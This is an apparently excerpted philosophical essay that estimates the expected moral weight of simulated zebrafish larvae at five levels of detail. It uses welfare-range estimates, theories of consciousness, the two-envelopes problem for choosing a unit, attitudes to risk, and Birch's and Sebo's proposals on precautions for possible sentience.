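The best-known estimates come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, whose Moral Weight Project compared the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species with that of humans. A creature's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at a given moment. The researchers assumed that only good and bad experiences affect how well a life goes, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. On these assumptions, an animal whose strongest feelings are a tenth as intense as a person's has a tenth of the person's moral weight at any given moment.

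One of the project's examples uses such a figure to value a better cage for a hen. Suppose a hen's welfare range is 10 per cent of a person's, and that for both of them the best feelings are as good as the worst are bad. The better cage takes the hen from half as badly off as she could be to a quarter. She gains a quarter of the negative half of her range, which equals 2.5 per cent of the distance between a neutral human life and a good one. Over a year, this improvement is therefore worth 0.025 years of healthy human life.

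No instrument measures the intensity of pain, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They started from theories about what pleasure and pain do for an animal. Feelings might mark things as good or bad, provide a common scale for comparing options, or help the animal learn. If so, animals that represent more of the world, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions might have more intense feelings. The researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that could indicate such differences, including parental care and reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else.

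Several models then turned the lists of traits into welfare ranges. The researchers adjusted the results for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than people do, using the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to each species. They thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that this speed roughly tracks the rate of experience. Finally, they multiplied by the probability that the species is sentient at all. With a human at 1, the results for a fish, a crustacean and an insect were:

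| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

These ranges are very wide. A shrimp might feel nothing, or its feelings might count for slightly more than a person's.

An expected weight also requires the mean, which can be far from the median when a few possible values are very large. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives means of 0.136 for salmon, 0.19 for shrimp and 0.044 for black soldier flies in a version of the estimates that includes neuron counts. Shrimp have a lower median than salmon but a higher mean, because the small chance that shrimp have very intense feelings raises their mean.

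In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer introduces *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the book that grew out of the project, and says it uses the same basic method. The book's means are higher, at 0.27 for shrimp and 0.073 for black soldier flies, and it gives 0.24 for carp. Fischer stands by the general conclusion that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain.

The researchers call their figures placeholders. They find it implausible that bees, with a median of 0.071, should have a larger welfare range than salmon, but they know of no principled way to correct this. They recorded each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. *The Welfare Range Table*, which reports the search for traits, found many gaps in the evidence and few findings that an animal lacks a trait. The researchers gave animals no credit for a trait when evidence was missing,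 so better evidence could raise the estimates. Dropping the assumption that only feelings matter to welfare might lower them by about two thirds.

The 11 species don't include zebrafish, and a five-day-old larva is much simpler than an adult salmon, so the salmon's figure is a very rough guide to the larva's. It is an even rougher guide to the simulated fish's.

### Counting neurons

Comparing neuron counts is a quicker way to estimate moral weight. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a zebrafish larva about 100,000, so the larva would have roughly a millionth of the person's weight. Shriver notes in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* that neuron counts are at least measurable and correlate to some extent with relevant cognitive abilities, and that using them is better than ignoring animals altogether.

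A brain can use its neurons for many things besides feeling. Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* finds no straightforward evidence, and no compelling argument, that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter to welfare. It recommends combining neuron counts with other measures. Neuron counts could matter more if a bigger brain contains more conscious systems, each with its own experiences, but Rethink Priorities left this hypothesis out of its estimates as too controversial.

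Neuron counts work even less well for simulations. The level 5 and level 4 fish both have 100,000 simulated neurons, so the count doesn't change when the programmer removes the cells' branches and chemistry. The level 3 fish has either 1,000 neurons or 100,000, depending on whether we count its nodes or the cells they stand for. The level 2 fish's units don't correspond to particular cells, and its programmer could add a million idle units without changing what the fish does. The level 1 fish has no simulated neurons, and a count of zero seems right only because we already doubt that the fish feels anything.

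### Which evidence still counts in a simulation

Most of what we know about animals' feelings comes from their behaviour, and all five simulated fish reproduce the larva's behaviour. To see why this is weaker evidence in their case, consider how a trait supports the claim that a creature is sentient. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio:

P(trait | sentient) / P(trait | not sentient)

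Suppose that 90 per cent of sentient animals learn to avoid places where they have had shocks, and that 30 per cent of non-sentient animals do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who starts with a credence of 1/6 that an animal is sentient has odds of 1 to 5. Learning that the animal avoids such places triples the odds to 3 to 5, a credence of 37.5 per cent. But a programmer gave the level 1 fish a danger score to make it avoid those places. It would do so whether or not it felt anything, so the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 1/6.

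A behaviour is better evidence if nobody built it in. The 2026 model of a fly's brain and nerve cord, for example, produced behaviour from a wiring map without training. Suppose a level 4 fish made from such a map hesitates between food and a shock just as living larvae do, although its programmer never considered the choice. The simulated fish probably weighs food against shocks by a mechanism like the larva's. This is a reason to treat the two alike, but we still need to know whether the larva feels anything.

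The programmer can also look inside the simulation for the functions that feelings might serve. In a level 4 fish, she could check whether threats and rewards feed into a common signal that guides choices and drives learning. But very simple programs can pass such tests. The level 1 fish's danger score marks places as bad, guides its choices and changes as it learns. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, observe that fairly trivial systems can satisfy almost any theory of consciousness if we interpret its requirements loosely enough.

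Adding up traits makes the problem worse. One of the Moral Weight Project's models gave equal weight to 37 traits related to pleasure and pain. A program with only one of these traits would get a welfare range of 1/37, or about 0.027, of a person's, if it were sentient at all. That is over 20,000 times the weight that a living larva gets from its neuron count. The project's researchers designed the method for farmed animals and reject extending it to organisms that are very unlikely to be sentient, so applying it mechanically to the crude fish would be a misuse.

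### Probabilities for digital systems

The Digital Consciousness Model of Shiller and colleagues is a recent attempt to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious, much as the Moral Weight Project estimated welfare ranges. It combines 13 "stances", which include established theories, such as global workspace theory, and looser views, such as that a thing is probably conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. Experts estimated how likely a system was to have each of 206 properties. The model then used likelihood ratios to calculate a probability of consciousness on each stance, and averaged these probabilities, weighting each stance by how plausible 13 other experts found it.

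The model started every system at a probability of 1/6, then raised it to 0.85 for humans and 0.49 for chickens. It lowered it to 0.08 for the large language models of 2024 and to 0.006 for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules. ELIZA's low score is encouraging because the level 1 fish also imitates a living thing with hand-written rules, and a method that scored ELIZA highly would be useless for simulated animals.

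Shiller and colleagues don't endorse these numbers as probabilities, because they depend heavily on the starting point. For example, if the model starts at 0.5 for humans, it ends at 0.95. They are more confident in the direction of each change and in how the systems rank. They name whole-brain simulations as a possible future application but haven't applied the model to any.

A simulated fish would probably have a different pattern of scores from a language model. The 2024 models scored best on the stances that emphasise complex thought and resemblance to a person, and a fish would score badly on both. The models scored poorly on the stance that emphasises control of a body, where a fish that steers through a simulated tank might do better if a simulated body counts. The average for language models therefore can't be used as the fish's probability, even though both are computer programs.

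*From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes five possibilities for the level of description at which experience depends on a system's organization: behaviour, computation, the system's own causal structure, its being an organism, or how an organism interacts with its environment. The probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on one's credence in these possibilities and one's reading of the evidence.

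Whether a simulated fish could feel the shock depends on which of the five possibilities is correct. If behaviour is what matters, even the level 1 fish has a chance of feeling it. If computation is what matters, the answer depends on how closely each fish's computations match the larva's. The other three possibilities could rule out feeling in every fish simulated on an ordinary computer.

### Theories that exclude every simulation

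Integrated information theory is the clearest example of a theory on which none of the five simulated fish might be conscious. On this theory, consciousness depends on the computer's circuits, not the program, and supporters think ordinary computers have very little integrated information (Φ). Even if a computer had a high Φ, any experience would belong to the machine, and we would have no reason to expect the machine to feel pain when the simulated fish receives a shock.

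Other researchers think that experience requires life. Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He also wrote *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026) with Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, the developer of integrated information theory. That paper argues from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. The three researchers have different reasons for doubting that computers are conscious, and they could all be wrong. But someone who takes any of them seriously should give some credence to the possibility that even a perfect simulation of a larva feels nothing.

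Not all of these theories rule out artificial consciousness. A physical circuit with the right causal structure could satisfy integrated information theory without containing a living cell. However, such a circuit would be an artificial fish brain rather than a program on an ordinary computer.

### Adding up the theories

To combine these considerations, list the theories of consciousness that deserve any credence. For each one, ask how likely a fish at fidelity *f* is to be sentient if the theory is true, and how large its welfare range would then be. The expected moral weight is

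W(f) = Σ c(T) × p(f, T) × r(f, T)

The sum runs over the theories *T*, where c(T) is the credence in the theory, p(f, T) is the probability that the fish is sentient if the theory is true, and r(f, T) is its welfare range if the theory is true and the fish is sentient. The credences must add up to 1, so the list has to include theories that exclude all simulations. The formula counts equal amounts of welfare equally, but anyone who thinks moral status comes in degrees could multiply each term by a further factor.

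The last two quantities are easy to confuse. Rethink Priorities' published welfare ranges already include the probability of sentience. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives salmon a mean probability of sentience of 0.451. If this probability is independent of the welfare range, the published mean range of 0.136 implies a range of about 0.3 for salmon that are sentient. Using 0.136 as *r* and then multiplying by 0.451 would count the uncertainty about sentience twice and give 0.061.

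In this example, which uses invented numbers, the theories fall into four groups. The first excludes all programs on ordinary computers, the second requires a counterpart for each neuron, the third requires only the right organization among populations of neurons, and the fourth requires only the right behaviour. The welfare range of a living larva, if larvae are sentient, is set to 1, and every group gives the larva a 0.6 probability of being sentient. Each entry below is a fish's probability of sentience multiplied by its welfare range, and the last row gives the credence-weighted sums.

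| What experience requires | Credence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than any program | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A counterpart for each neuron | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.6 × 1 |
| The right populations | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 × 1 |
| The right behaviour | 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 × 1 |
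| **Expected weight** | | **0.015** | **0.06** | **0.16** | **0.26** | **0.30** |

For the level 3 fish, the first two groups contribute nothing, the third contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10, and the fourth contributes 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06, for a total of 0.16. The fish's welfare range is as large as the larva's because averaging does not necessarily weaken a pain. The level 2 fish gets a small contribution from the third group because training might, by chance, have produced something like the right populations.

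The level 1 fish gets all its weight from theories that require only the right behaviour, so someone who rejects those theories completely should give it zero weight. The level 5 fish has half the expected weight of a living larva, which is 0.6, because half the credence goes to theories on which it feels nothing.

Credence in the first group lowers the weight of every simulated fish by the same proportion. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other three groups shrank in proportion, all the weights would fall to a fifth of their former values, leaving 0.003 at level 1 and 0.06 at level 5. The level 5 fish would still have 20 times the weight of the level 1 fish. Doubts about whether computers can be conscious therefore greatly affect how simulated fish compare with living ones, but not how simulated fish compare with one another.

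### Why an unknown threshold gives a gradual slope

In the example, expected weight rises at every level, although the theories could easily imply that experience begins abruptly. It rises because nobody knows which level is the threshold, so the estimate is an average over the possible ones. Suppose a simulated fish has the full weight of a sentient larva at or above a threshold level *T*, and no weight below it. Suppose also that level 5 is detailed enough if any simulation is, and let *s* be the probability that a simulation can be sentient at all.

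If a simulation can be sentient, a fish at level *f* has a weight of 1 when the threshold is at *f* or lower, and 0 otherwise. The average of something that is 1 with probability *q* and 0 the rest of the time is *q*. The expected weight is therefore

W(f) = s × P(T ≤ f)

Moving up a level adds one more place where the threshold could already have been crossed. The expected weight can't fall, and it rises by exactly

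W(f) − W(f − 1) = s × P(T = f)

So expected weight jumps at a level only if we are fairly confident that the threshold is there. If all five levels are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible thresholds already reached | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Expected weight | 0.2 × s | 0.4 × s | 0.6 × s | 0.8 × s | 1.0 × s |

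If there is a 50 per cent chance that any simulation can be sentient, the weights run from 0.1 to 0.5 in equal steps. Adding levels makes the steps smaller, just as each merge between level 4 and level 3 lowered credence by only 1/99,000.

The expected weight doesn't have to rise evenly with the level of detail. Someone might assign a probability of 0.05 to the threshold being at level 1, 0.05 to level 2, 0.2 to level 3, 0.4 to level 4 and 0.3 to level 5. The expected weights at the five levels are then 0.05*s*, 0.10*s*, 0.30*s*, 0.70*s* and *s*. The largest rise comes at level 4, where the simulation first has a counterpart for each neuron.

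Believers in a threshold and believers in degrees can therefore assign the same expected weights. If experience comes in degrees and a fish at level *f* has *f*/5 of the larva's weight, the five weights are again 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, each multiplied by *s*. Shiller and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, which treats consciousness as either present or absent. They suggest that someone who thinks consciousness comes in degrees could read the results as expected amounts of it.

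The two views give different expected weights once we learn more. If scientists discovered a threshold at level 4, the first three fish would lose all their weight, and the level 4 fish would rise to the same weight as the level 5 fish. If they confirmed that experience comes in degrees, the level 1 fish would definitely feel something, provided any simulation can. Until then, someone who cares only about expected weight has no reason to treat level 3 as a safe level at which to stop, even if they are certain there is a sharp line somewhere.

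As a simulation becomes less detailed, its expected weight falls gradually but the computation it needs falls steeply, so most of the expected weight could belong to the less detailed fish. Using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, the computation needed for one level 5 fish could run at least 125 level 4 fish, not counting the computation for synapses. With equal credence in each threshold, the level 5 fish has an expected weight of *s*, and the 125 level 4 fish have 100 × *s* between them. The level 5 fish would match them only if each level 4 fish had less than a hundredth of its weight.

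### Choosing the unit

A programmer who has to weigh harm to simulated fish against benefits to people must compare the moral weight of a larva with that of a person, which has not been necessary so far. The result can depend on whether she uses the larva or the person as the unit.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a choice between helping one human and helping two elephants. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all animals count equally, and a 50 per cent chance that moral weight depends on brain size, with each elephant counting for a quarter of a human. If helping the human is worth 1 on both views, helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 1/2 on the second. The average is 1.25, so we should help the elephants. But if helping the two elephants is worth 1 on both views, helping the human is worth 1/2 on the first view and 2 on the second. The average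 is again 1.25, so we should help the human.

Tomasik compares this to the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2, which averages 1.25*x*, so you should swap. By the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat *x* as a fixed amount. If the envelopes contain £100 and £200, *x* is £100 when you would gain by swapping and £200 when you would lose, so you are equally likely to gain or lose £100. Ackermans (2025) traces some versions of the paradox to this kind of error, the failure to account for uncertainty about the unit of measurement.

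For simulated fish, the two answers can differ enormously. Suppose a level 5 fish is definitely sentient, but we are undecided between two views of its welfare range. Its range is a tenth of a person's on one view and a millionth on the other, which relies on neuron counts.

| | First view | Second view | Average | Fish that equal one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fish, in persons | 0.1 | 0.000001 | about 0.05 | about 20 |
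| Value of a person, in fish | 10 | 1,000,000 | 500,005 | 500,005 |

In the first row, shocking 21 fish is worse than doing something equally bad to one person, while in the second it would take more than half a million fish. The results differ because, with the person as the unit, the average depends almost entirely on the view that gives fish more moral weight, and with the fish as the unit, it depends on the view that gives them less.

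Using the simulated fish as the unit has another disadvantage. If the fish feels nothing, no number of fish equals one person, so any chance of this makes the expected number of fish per person infinite. A 1 per cent credence in integrated information theory could then be enough to give the fish no weight at all. That can't be right, because the same reasoning would let us ignore any animal whose sentience was slightly in doubt.

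*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for using the human unit. We know how bad pain is from our own experience, and learning which theory of consciousness is true wouldn't change how much a toothache hurts. If human pain is equally bad on both views of the fish, then only the fish's value is uncertain, and the average of about 0.05 is the right one. The essay describes this reasoning as less convincing when theories base value on fundamentally different things, for example when one holds that phenomenal consciousness is real and another that it is an illusion.

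Whether human pain stays the same on both views may also depend on why neuron counts matter. If a small brain makes a fish's pain fainter, a person's pain is the same on both views, and we should use it as the unit. But if a large brain contains many conscious systems that each feel the pain, a person's toothache involves far more pain on the second view than on the first. The fish's pain could then be the same on both views, in which case we should use it as the unit, as long as we are certain that the fish is sentient. The ratio of a million to one is compatible with either explanation, so we can't choose a unit until we know which one the second view is based on.

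It may be misleading to estimate the simulated fish's weight relative to a living larva's and multiply by the larva's weight relative to a person's. The larva's weight may itself depend on which theory is true, and theories that give high weight to animals may give little to computers. Shiller and colleagues found that chickens did very well on the stances that emphasise similarity to living things and control of a body, the two on which the 2024 language models did worst.

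To estimate a simulated organism's expected moral weight, we should work out its weight in human units under each theory and only then average. Suppose we give equal credence to two theories. On a biological theory, a fish larva has a tenth of a person's weight and a simulated larva has none. On a computational theory, the larva and a detailed simulation of it each have a hundredth of a person's weight. The simulation's expected weight is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005 of a person's. If we instead multiply the simulation's average weight relative to the larva (0.5) by the larva's average weight relative to a person (0.055), we get 0.0275, which is more than five times too high. The error arises because the larva's average includes its weight under the biological theory, on which the simulation has none.

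## Acting on small, uncertain or indefinite weights

Someone who thinks experience comes in degrees and someone who believes in an unknown threshold can give a simulated fish the same expected moral weight, but they may still have reasons to treat it differently. The first thinks the fish definitely has that weight, while the second arrives at it by averaging over the possibilities that the fish matters as much as a living larva and that it doesn't matter at all.

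### A billion shocks

Suppose a laboratory plans to give one shock to each of a billion simulated fish, all running the same crude program. A living larva that definitely feels its shock has a weight of 1. If experience comes in degrees, it might be certain that each simulated fish has a weight of 0.001 (the low-weight shoal). If there is a threshold, there might be a 0.1 per cent chance that the program is above it and every fish has a weight of 1, and a 99.9 per cent chance that every fish has a weight of 0 (the long-shot shoal).

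The expected harm to each shoal is a billion times 0.001, which equals the harm of shocking a million larvae. The low-weight shoal is certain to suffer that much. The long-shot shoal has a 99.9 per cent chance of suffering no harm and a 0.1 per cent chance of suffering a thousand times as much.

Large numbers make risks predictable when the risks are independent. An insurer that covers a million houses in different towns can forecast fairly well how many will burn down in a year. Similarly, if each fish had its own separate 0.1 per cent chance of feeling the shock, the number that felt it would almost certainly be within a few thousand of a million. But the fish all run the same program, so either all of them feel the shock or none of them does, much as a single flood can damage every house on a flood plain. Adding more fish increases the number that might feel the shock without changing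 the chance that any of them do.

For *N* fish that each have a probability *p* of having a weight of 1, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the average weight per fish is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows if the chances are separate (ρ = 0), but stays at p(1 − p) for any *N* if all the fish share one chance (ρ = 1). Running several different programs would reduce the risk a little but not remove it, because a theory on which no ordinary computer program feels anything applies to all of them.

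### Two kinds of caution

Suppose the laboratory could avoid the shocks by using a slower method, and measures the downside of switching in larva shocks. Someone who maximizes expected value would accept a downside of up to a million larva shocks to spare either shoal. People who dislike risk might answer differently for the long-shot shoal, depending on which risk they dislike.

One way to model such caution is to start with the value of the worse outcome and add the gain from the better one, multiplied by the square of the better outcome's probability instead of the probability itself. Someone who fears a moral disaster would apply this to the amount of pain in the world. For the long-shot shoal, the better outcome is no pain, with a probability of 0.999. Its square is about 0.998, so this person treats the disaster as if its chance were nearly 0.2 per cent and would accept a loss of almost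 two million to prevent it.

Someone who hates wasted effort would apply the same method to the good that their own sacrifice does. The better outcome, in which the sacrifice prevents a billion real pains, has a probability of 0.001. The square of that is one in a million, so they would make a sacrifice equivalent to at most 1,000 pains.

| | Low-weight shoal | Long-shot shoal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nothing is at stake | 0 | 99.9% |
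| Greatest possible harm | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Highest acceptable cost, on expected value | 1 million | 1 million |
| Highest acceptable cost, for someone who fears disaster | 1 million | 1,999,000 |
| Highest acceptable cost, for someone who hates wasted effort | 1 million | 1,000 |

Both of these people are cautious, yet one would pay about 2,000 times as much as the other to spare the long-shot shoal, so "err on the side of caution" is incomplete advice. Żuradzki, commenting on Jonathan Birch's proposals for protecting possibly sentient beings, similarly asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion that lead to different policies.

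Some people also give less weight to a gamble when its odds are unclear. Nobody can show that the long-shot shoal's chance of feeling anything is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.01 or 1 per cent, so the expected harm could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million. Discounting for unclear odds would give less weight to many of the most numerous creatures, since Rethink Priorities (2023) found that the most abundant wild animals have relatively low and vague probabilities of sentience. Crude simulations are likely to have low and vague probabilities too.

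### Finding out first

Suppose using the slower method is as bad as 400,000 larva shocks. On expected value, it is worth using for either shoal. Now suppose the laboratory could first find out for certain whether the program feels anything. This would change nothing for the low-weight shoal, because we have assumed that each fish definitely has a weight of 0.001. For the long-shot shoal, the laboratory would usually learn that the shocks were harmless, and would need the slower method only one time in a thousand. The expected harm from using the slower method would fall from 400,000 larva shocks to 400, so finding out is worth up to 399,600 larva shocks.

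An imperfect test would also help. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of sentient programs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, and the laboratory uses the slower method whenever the test is positive. Using the slower method after positive results costs an average of 20,340, and the chance of missing a sentient program adds 100,000. The total of 120,340 is about 280,000 less than the cost without the test, even though a program that tested positive would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being sentient.

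Nobody has such a test, and Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, doubts there will ever be a definitive one. Still, believers in a threshold have a reason to postpone the experiment while research continues, if it has some prospect of success. They could also save copies of the fish. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the budget on this. A saved fish could have a better life later if it turned out to be sentient, but this wouldn't undo the shocks.

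### More fish or more detail

A fixed computing budget can run a few detailed fish or many crude ones. If a fish at fidelity *f* has an expected weight of w(f) and takes c(f) units of computing to run, the weight per unit of computing is

w(f)/c(f)

Suppose a crude simulated fish takes 1/10,000 as much computation as a detailed one and has 1/100 of its moral weight. The computation needed for one detailed fish could then run 10,000 crude ones, with a combined weight of 10,000 × 1/100, or 100 times that of the detailed fish. The detailed fish would outweigh them only if each crude fish had less than 1/10,000 of its weight.

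If each of the 10,000 crude fish certainly has 1/100 of the detailed fish's weight, the shoal certainly matters 100 times as much as the detailed fish. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the crude fish all have full weight, and otherwise they have none, the detailed fish probably matters more than the whole shoal, assuming that the detailed fish is sentient. Someone who hates wasting effort might therefore protect the detailed fish first, even though the shoal has the larger expected weight.

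Switching to crude fish reduces expected harm only if the number of fish rises less than a hundredfold. A scientist who needs exactly 1,000 fish cuts the expected harm to a hundredth by switching, but a games company that always fills its servers makes it 100 times greater. So a rule that encouraged cruder simulations could backfire if it didn't also limit how many simulations people ran.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. If so, w(f) falls very steeply among the simplest programs, and even a vast number of level 1 fish might matter little. But they also observe that many theories, read literally, allow exceedingly simple systems to be conscious to some degree, though the theories or these readings could be wrong. They think running the same computation twice as fast produces the same experience in half the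 time. A faster computer would therefore increase the number of shocks per hour but not the weight per unit of computing.

The ratio could be highest at either end of the scale. The philosopher Jeff Sebo expects the best future population to consist of either very many small beings, such as insects or simple AI programs, or a few enormous ones. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) discusses this prediction in a review of recent books by Sebo, Birch and the anthropologist Webb Keane.

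### When numbers outweigh everything else

Expected value can favour the most numerous creatures even if each has a tiny weight. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity equals that of 10 trillion people, over a thousand times the human population. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that they have this capacity, their expected total is still more than a hundred times humanity's.

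Simulated animals could be even more numerous, and when the probabilities are very small, the expected harm depends on guesswork. Suppose someone gives a level 1 fish a one-in-a-billion chance of feeling what a larva feels, and expects people to shock such fish 10^15 times. The expected harm equals that of a million larva shocks. If the chance is one in a trillion, it equals that of 1,000. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between those two probabilities.

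Sebo accepts in principle that a population of ants would be better than a human one if the ants had more pleasure in total. He resists acting on this because it would be hard to ensure that insects had good lives, and because human survival might eventually allow many more happy beings to exist. He gives a similar reply to the argument that a tiny chance of sentience in microbes could outweigh every human interest. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that these replies depend on circumstances. If it became easy to simulate trillions of contented fish, Sebo's principles might require doing so even if it greatly harmed people.

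Compromise can sometimes limit the damage. Bostrom and Shulman imagine giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that benefit enormously from them, and 0.01 per cent to humans. Judged by total happiness, this would be almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might also be over 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything, because of the wealth that digital minds would make possible. A laboratory that doubts its fish feel anything could likewise make small concessions, such as removing shocks that its experiment doesn't need, but it would still have to decide whether to make large ones.

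### A minimum probability

One way to stop tiny chances from dominating decisions is to ignore them. Sebo and Long, in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, argue that we should give at least some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, which they assume for the sake of argument to mean a chance of at least 0.1 per cent. They chose a high threshold to avoid being accused of rigging the argument in favour of AI systems, and think the right one is much lower. Monton has catalogued the thresholds philosophers usually propose, which range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 quadrillion.

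Sebo and Long illustrate the idea with a particle collider that might create a black hole and destroy the planet. If the chance is one in a thousand, we should at least consider it before switching the machine on. They leave open whether to multiply the harm by its probability or to assume it will happen, as one version of the precautionary principle recommends. For the long-shot shoal, which is exactly at their threshold, multiplying gives a million larva shocks and assuming the harm will happen gives a billion. For the low-weight shoal, both methods give a million.

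The threshold matters little for simulated fish. Someone who thinks each of the 99,000 merges equally likely to end all experience could ignore only the last 99 fish in the series, because their credence reaches 0.1 per cent only after 98,901 merges. For cruder programs, the threshold creates a sudden jump. On expected value, a billion fish with a 0.1 per cent chance of full weight would count as much as a million larvae, but if the chance were slightly lower, the threshold would reduce their weight to nothing.

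A rule based on the probability of consciousness also favours low but certain weights. A fish that certainly has a millionth of a larva's weight passes the test easily, while one with a 0.05 per cent chance of full weight fails it, although its expected weight is 500 times greater. Someone who wanted to ignore trivial harms as well as improbable ones would need a second threshold for weight, but a billion trivial harms might add up to a significant one.

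It also matters whether we apply the threshold to each creature or to the whole action. If a billion creatures each had a separate 0.01 per cent chance of feeling pain, we could dismiss each one as below the threshold, yet about 100,000 would almost certainly suffer. A better rule would consider the chance that the action harms anyone. For simulated fish that run identical programs, that chance is the same as the chance that it harms a given fish.

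### Birch's proportionate precautions

Birch sorts systems into categories instead of assigning each one a number. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to let us identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Systems that don't meet this standard, but plausibly could after further research, are "investigation priorities". Birch holds that anyone whose decisions create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate must consider which precautions are proportionate to those risks.

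Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide which precautions are proportionate. The panels would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent. A precaution is not reasonably necessary if a less harmful one would reduce the risk enough. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, adds that decision makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were too confident that sentience was absent.

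Under this framework, a simulated animal's status depends partly on the status of the original. Birch discusses OpenWorm, a project to reproduce the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* neuron by neuron. In 2014, its developers put an early version into a Lego robot, which stopped when something stimulated its "nose". A complete emulation would need more than a map of connections, because single neurons also process information. In one neuron, one part tracks the position of the worm's head, another tracks the strength of a smell, and the neuron combines the two to steer. But even a complete emulation would not be a sentience candidate, because the worm itself is only an investigation priority.

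By contrast, Birch thinks we must treat a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it shows the behaviour that made the original a candidate. He grants that sentience might depend on details too fine to affect behaviour, but thinks we shouldn't risk assuming that it does. The proposal applies most clearly to adults. He counts adult insects as candidates but insect larvae only as investigation priorities, and he says research on vertebrates should now focus on their juvenile and larval stages. We may therefore need to know more about living zebrafish larvae before we can decide the status of a simulated one.

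Birch discounts signs of sentience that a system shows only because someone built or trained it to show them. He calls this the gaming problem. His example is the robotic patients at Imperial College London that help train doctors by making pained faces when pressed. The level 1 and level 2 fish have the same problem. Birch doesn't think it affects neuron-by-neuron emulations, or virtual creatures that evolve behaviour such as tending their wounds without ever encountering a real animal. The level 3 fish is harder to place, since it copies the brain's organization but not its neurons.

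Birch sees possible benefits in emulated animals, which might replace living ones in experiments. He suggests licensing companies that attempt to create artificial sentience candidates, under a code that could require independent review and disclosure of how many candidates they produce. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating artificial experience. Birch takes this stricter proposal seriously but leans towards regulation because a ban might sacrifice too much.

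Under Birch's framework, the low-weight shoal would probably deserve precautions if its sentience were well established, however slight it was. The long-shot shoal might get none, since a 0.1 per cent chance may not be a "realistic possibility". Birch's reason for leaving very improbable theories out of a panel's discussions is practical, as there are too many of them and their implications conflict. Leaving them out makes decisions manageable, but two shoals with the same expected weight could then receive very different protection.

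### Objections to Birch and Sebo

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Birch and Sebo start from principles that could have radical consequences and then recommend fairly modest changes. They first ask what precaution requires beyond weighing expected value. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 isn't especially cautious, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 is cautious in a stricter sense, because the expected loss is only 5. They find it unclear whether Birch wants precaution in this stricter sense.

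Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly presumed she was unconscious and who later described her pain and fear. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that expected value already explains why her doctors should have sedated her, since sedation had little downside and her suffering was severe. Cases are harder when either choice would do serious harm. If a runaway trolley will kill either a neighbour or ten million ants, it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one. They also contrast Birch's burden of proof, which falls on those who might harm a sentient being, with John Stuart Mill's, which falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. They see no reason why Birch's kind of caution should always take priority.

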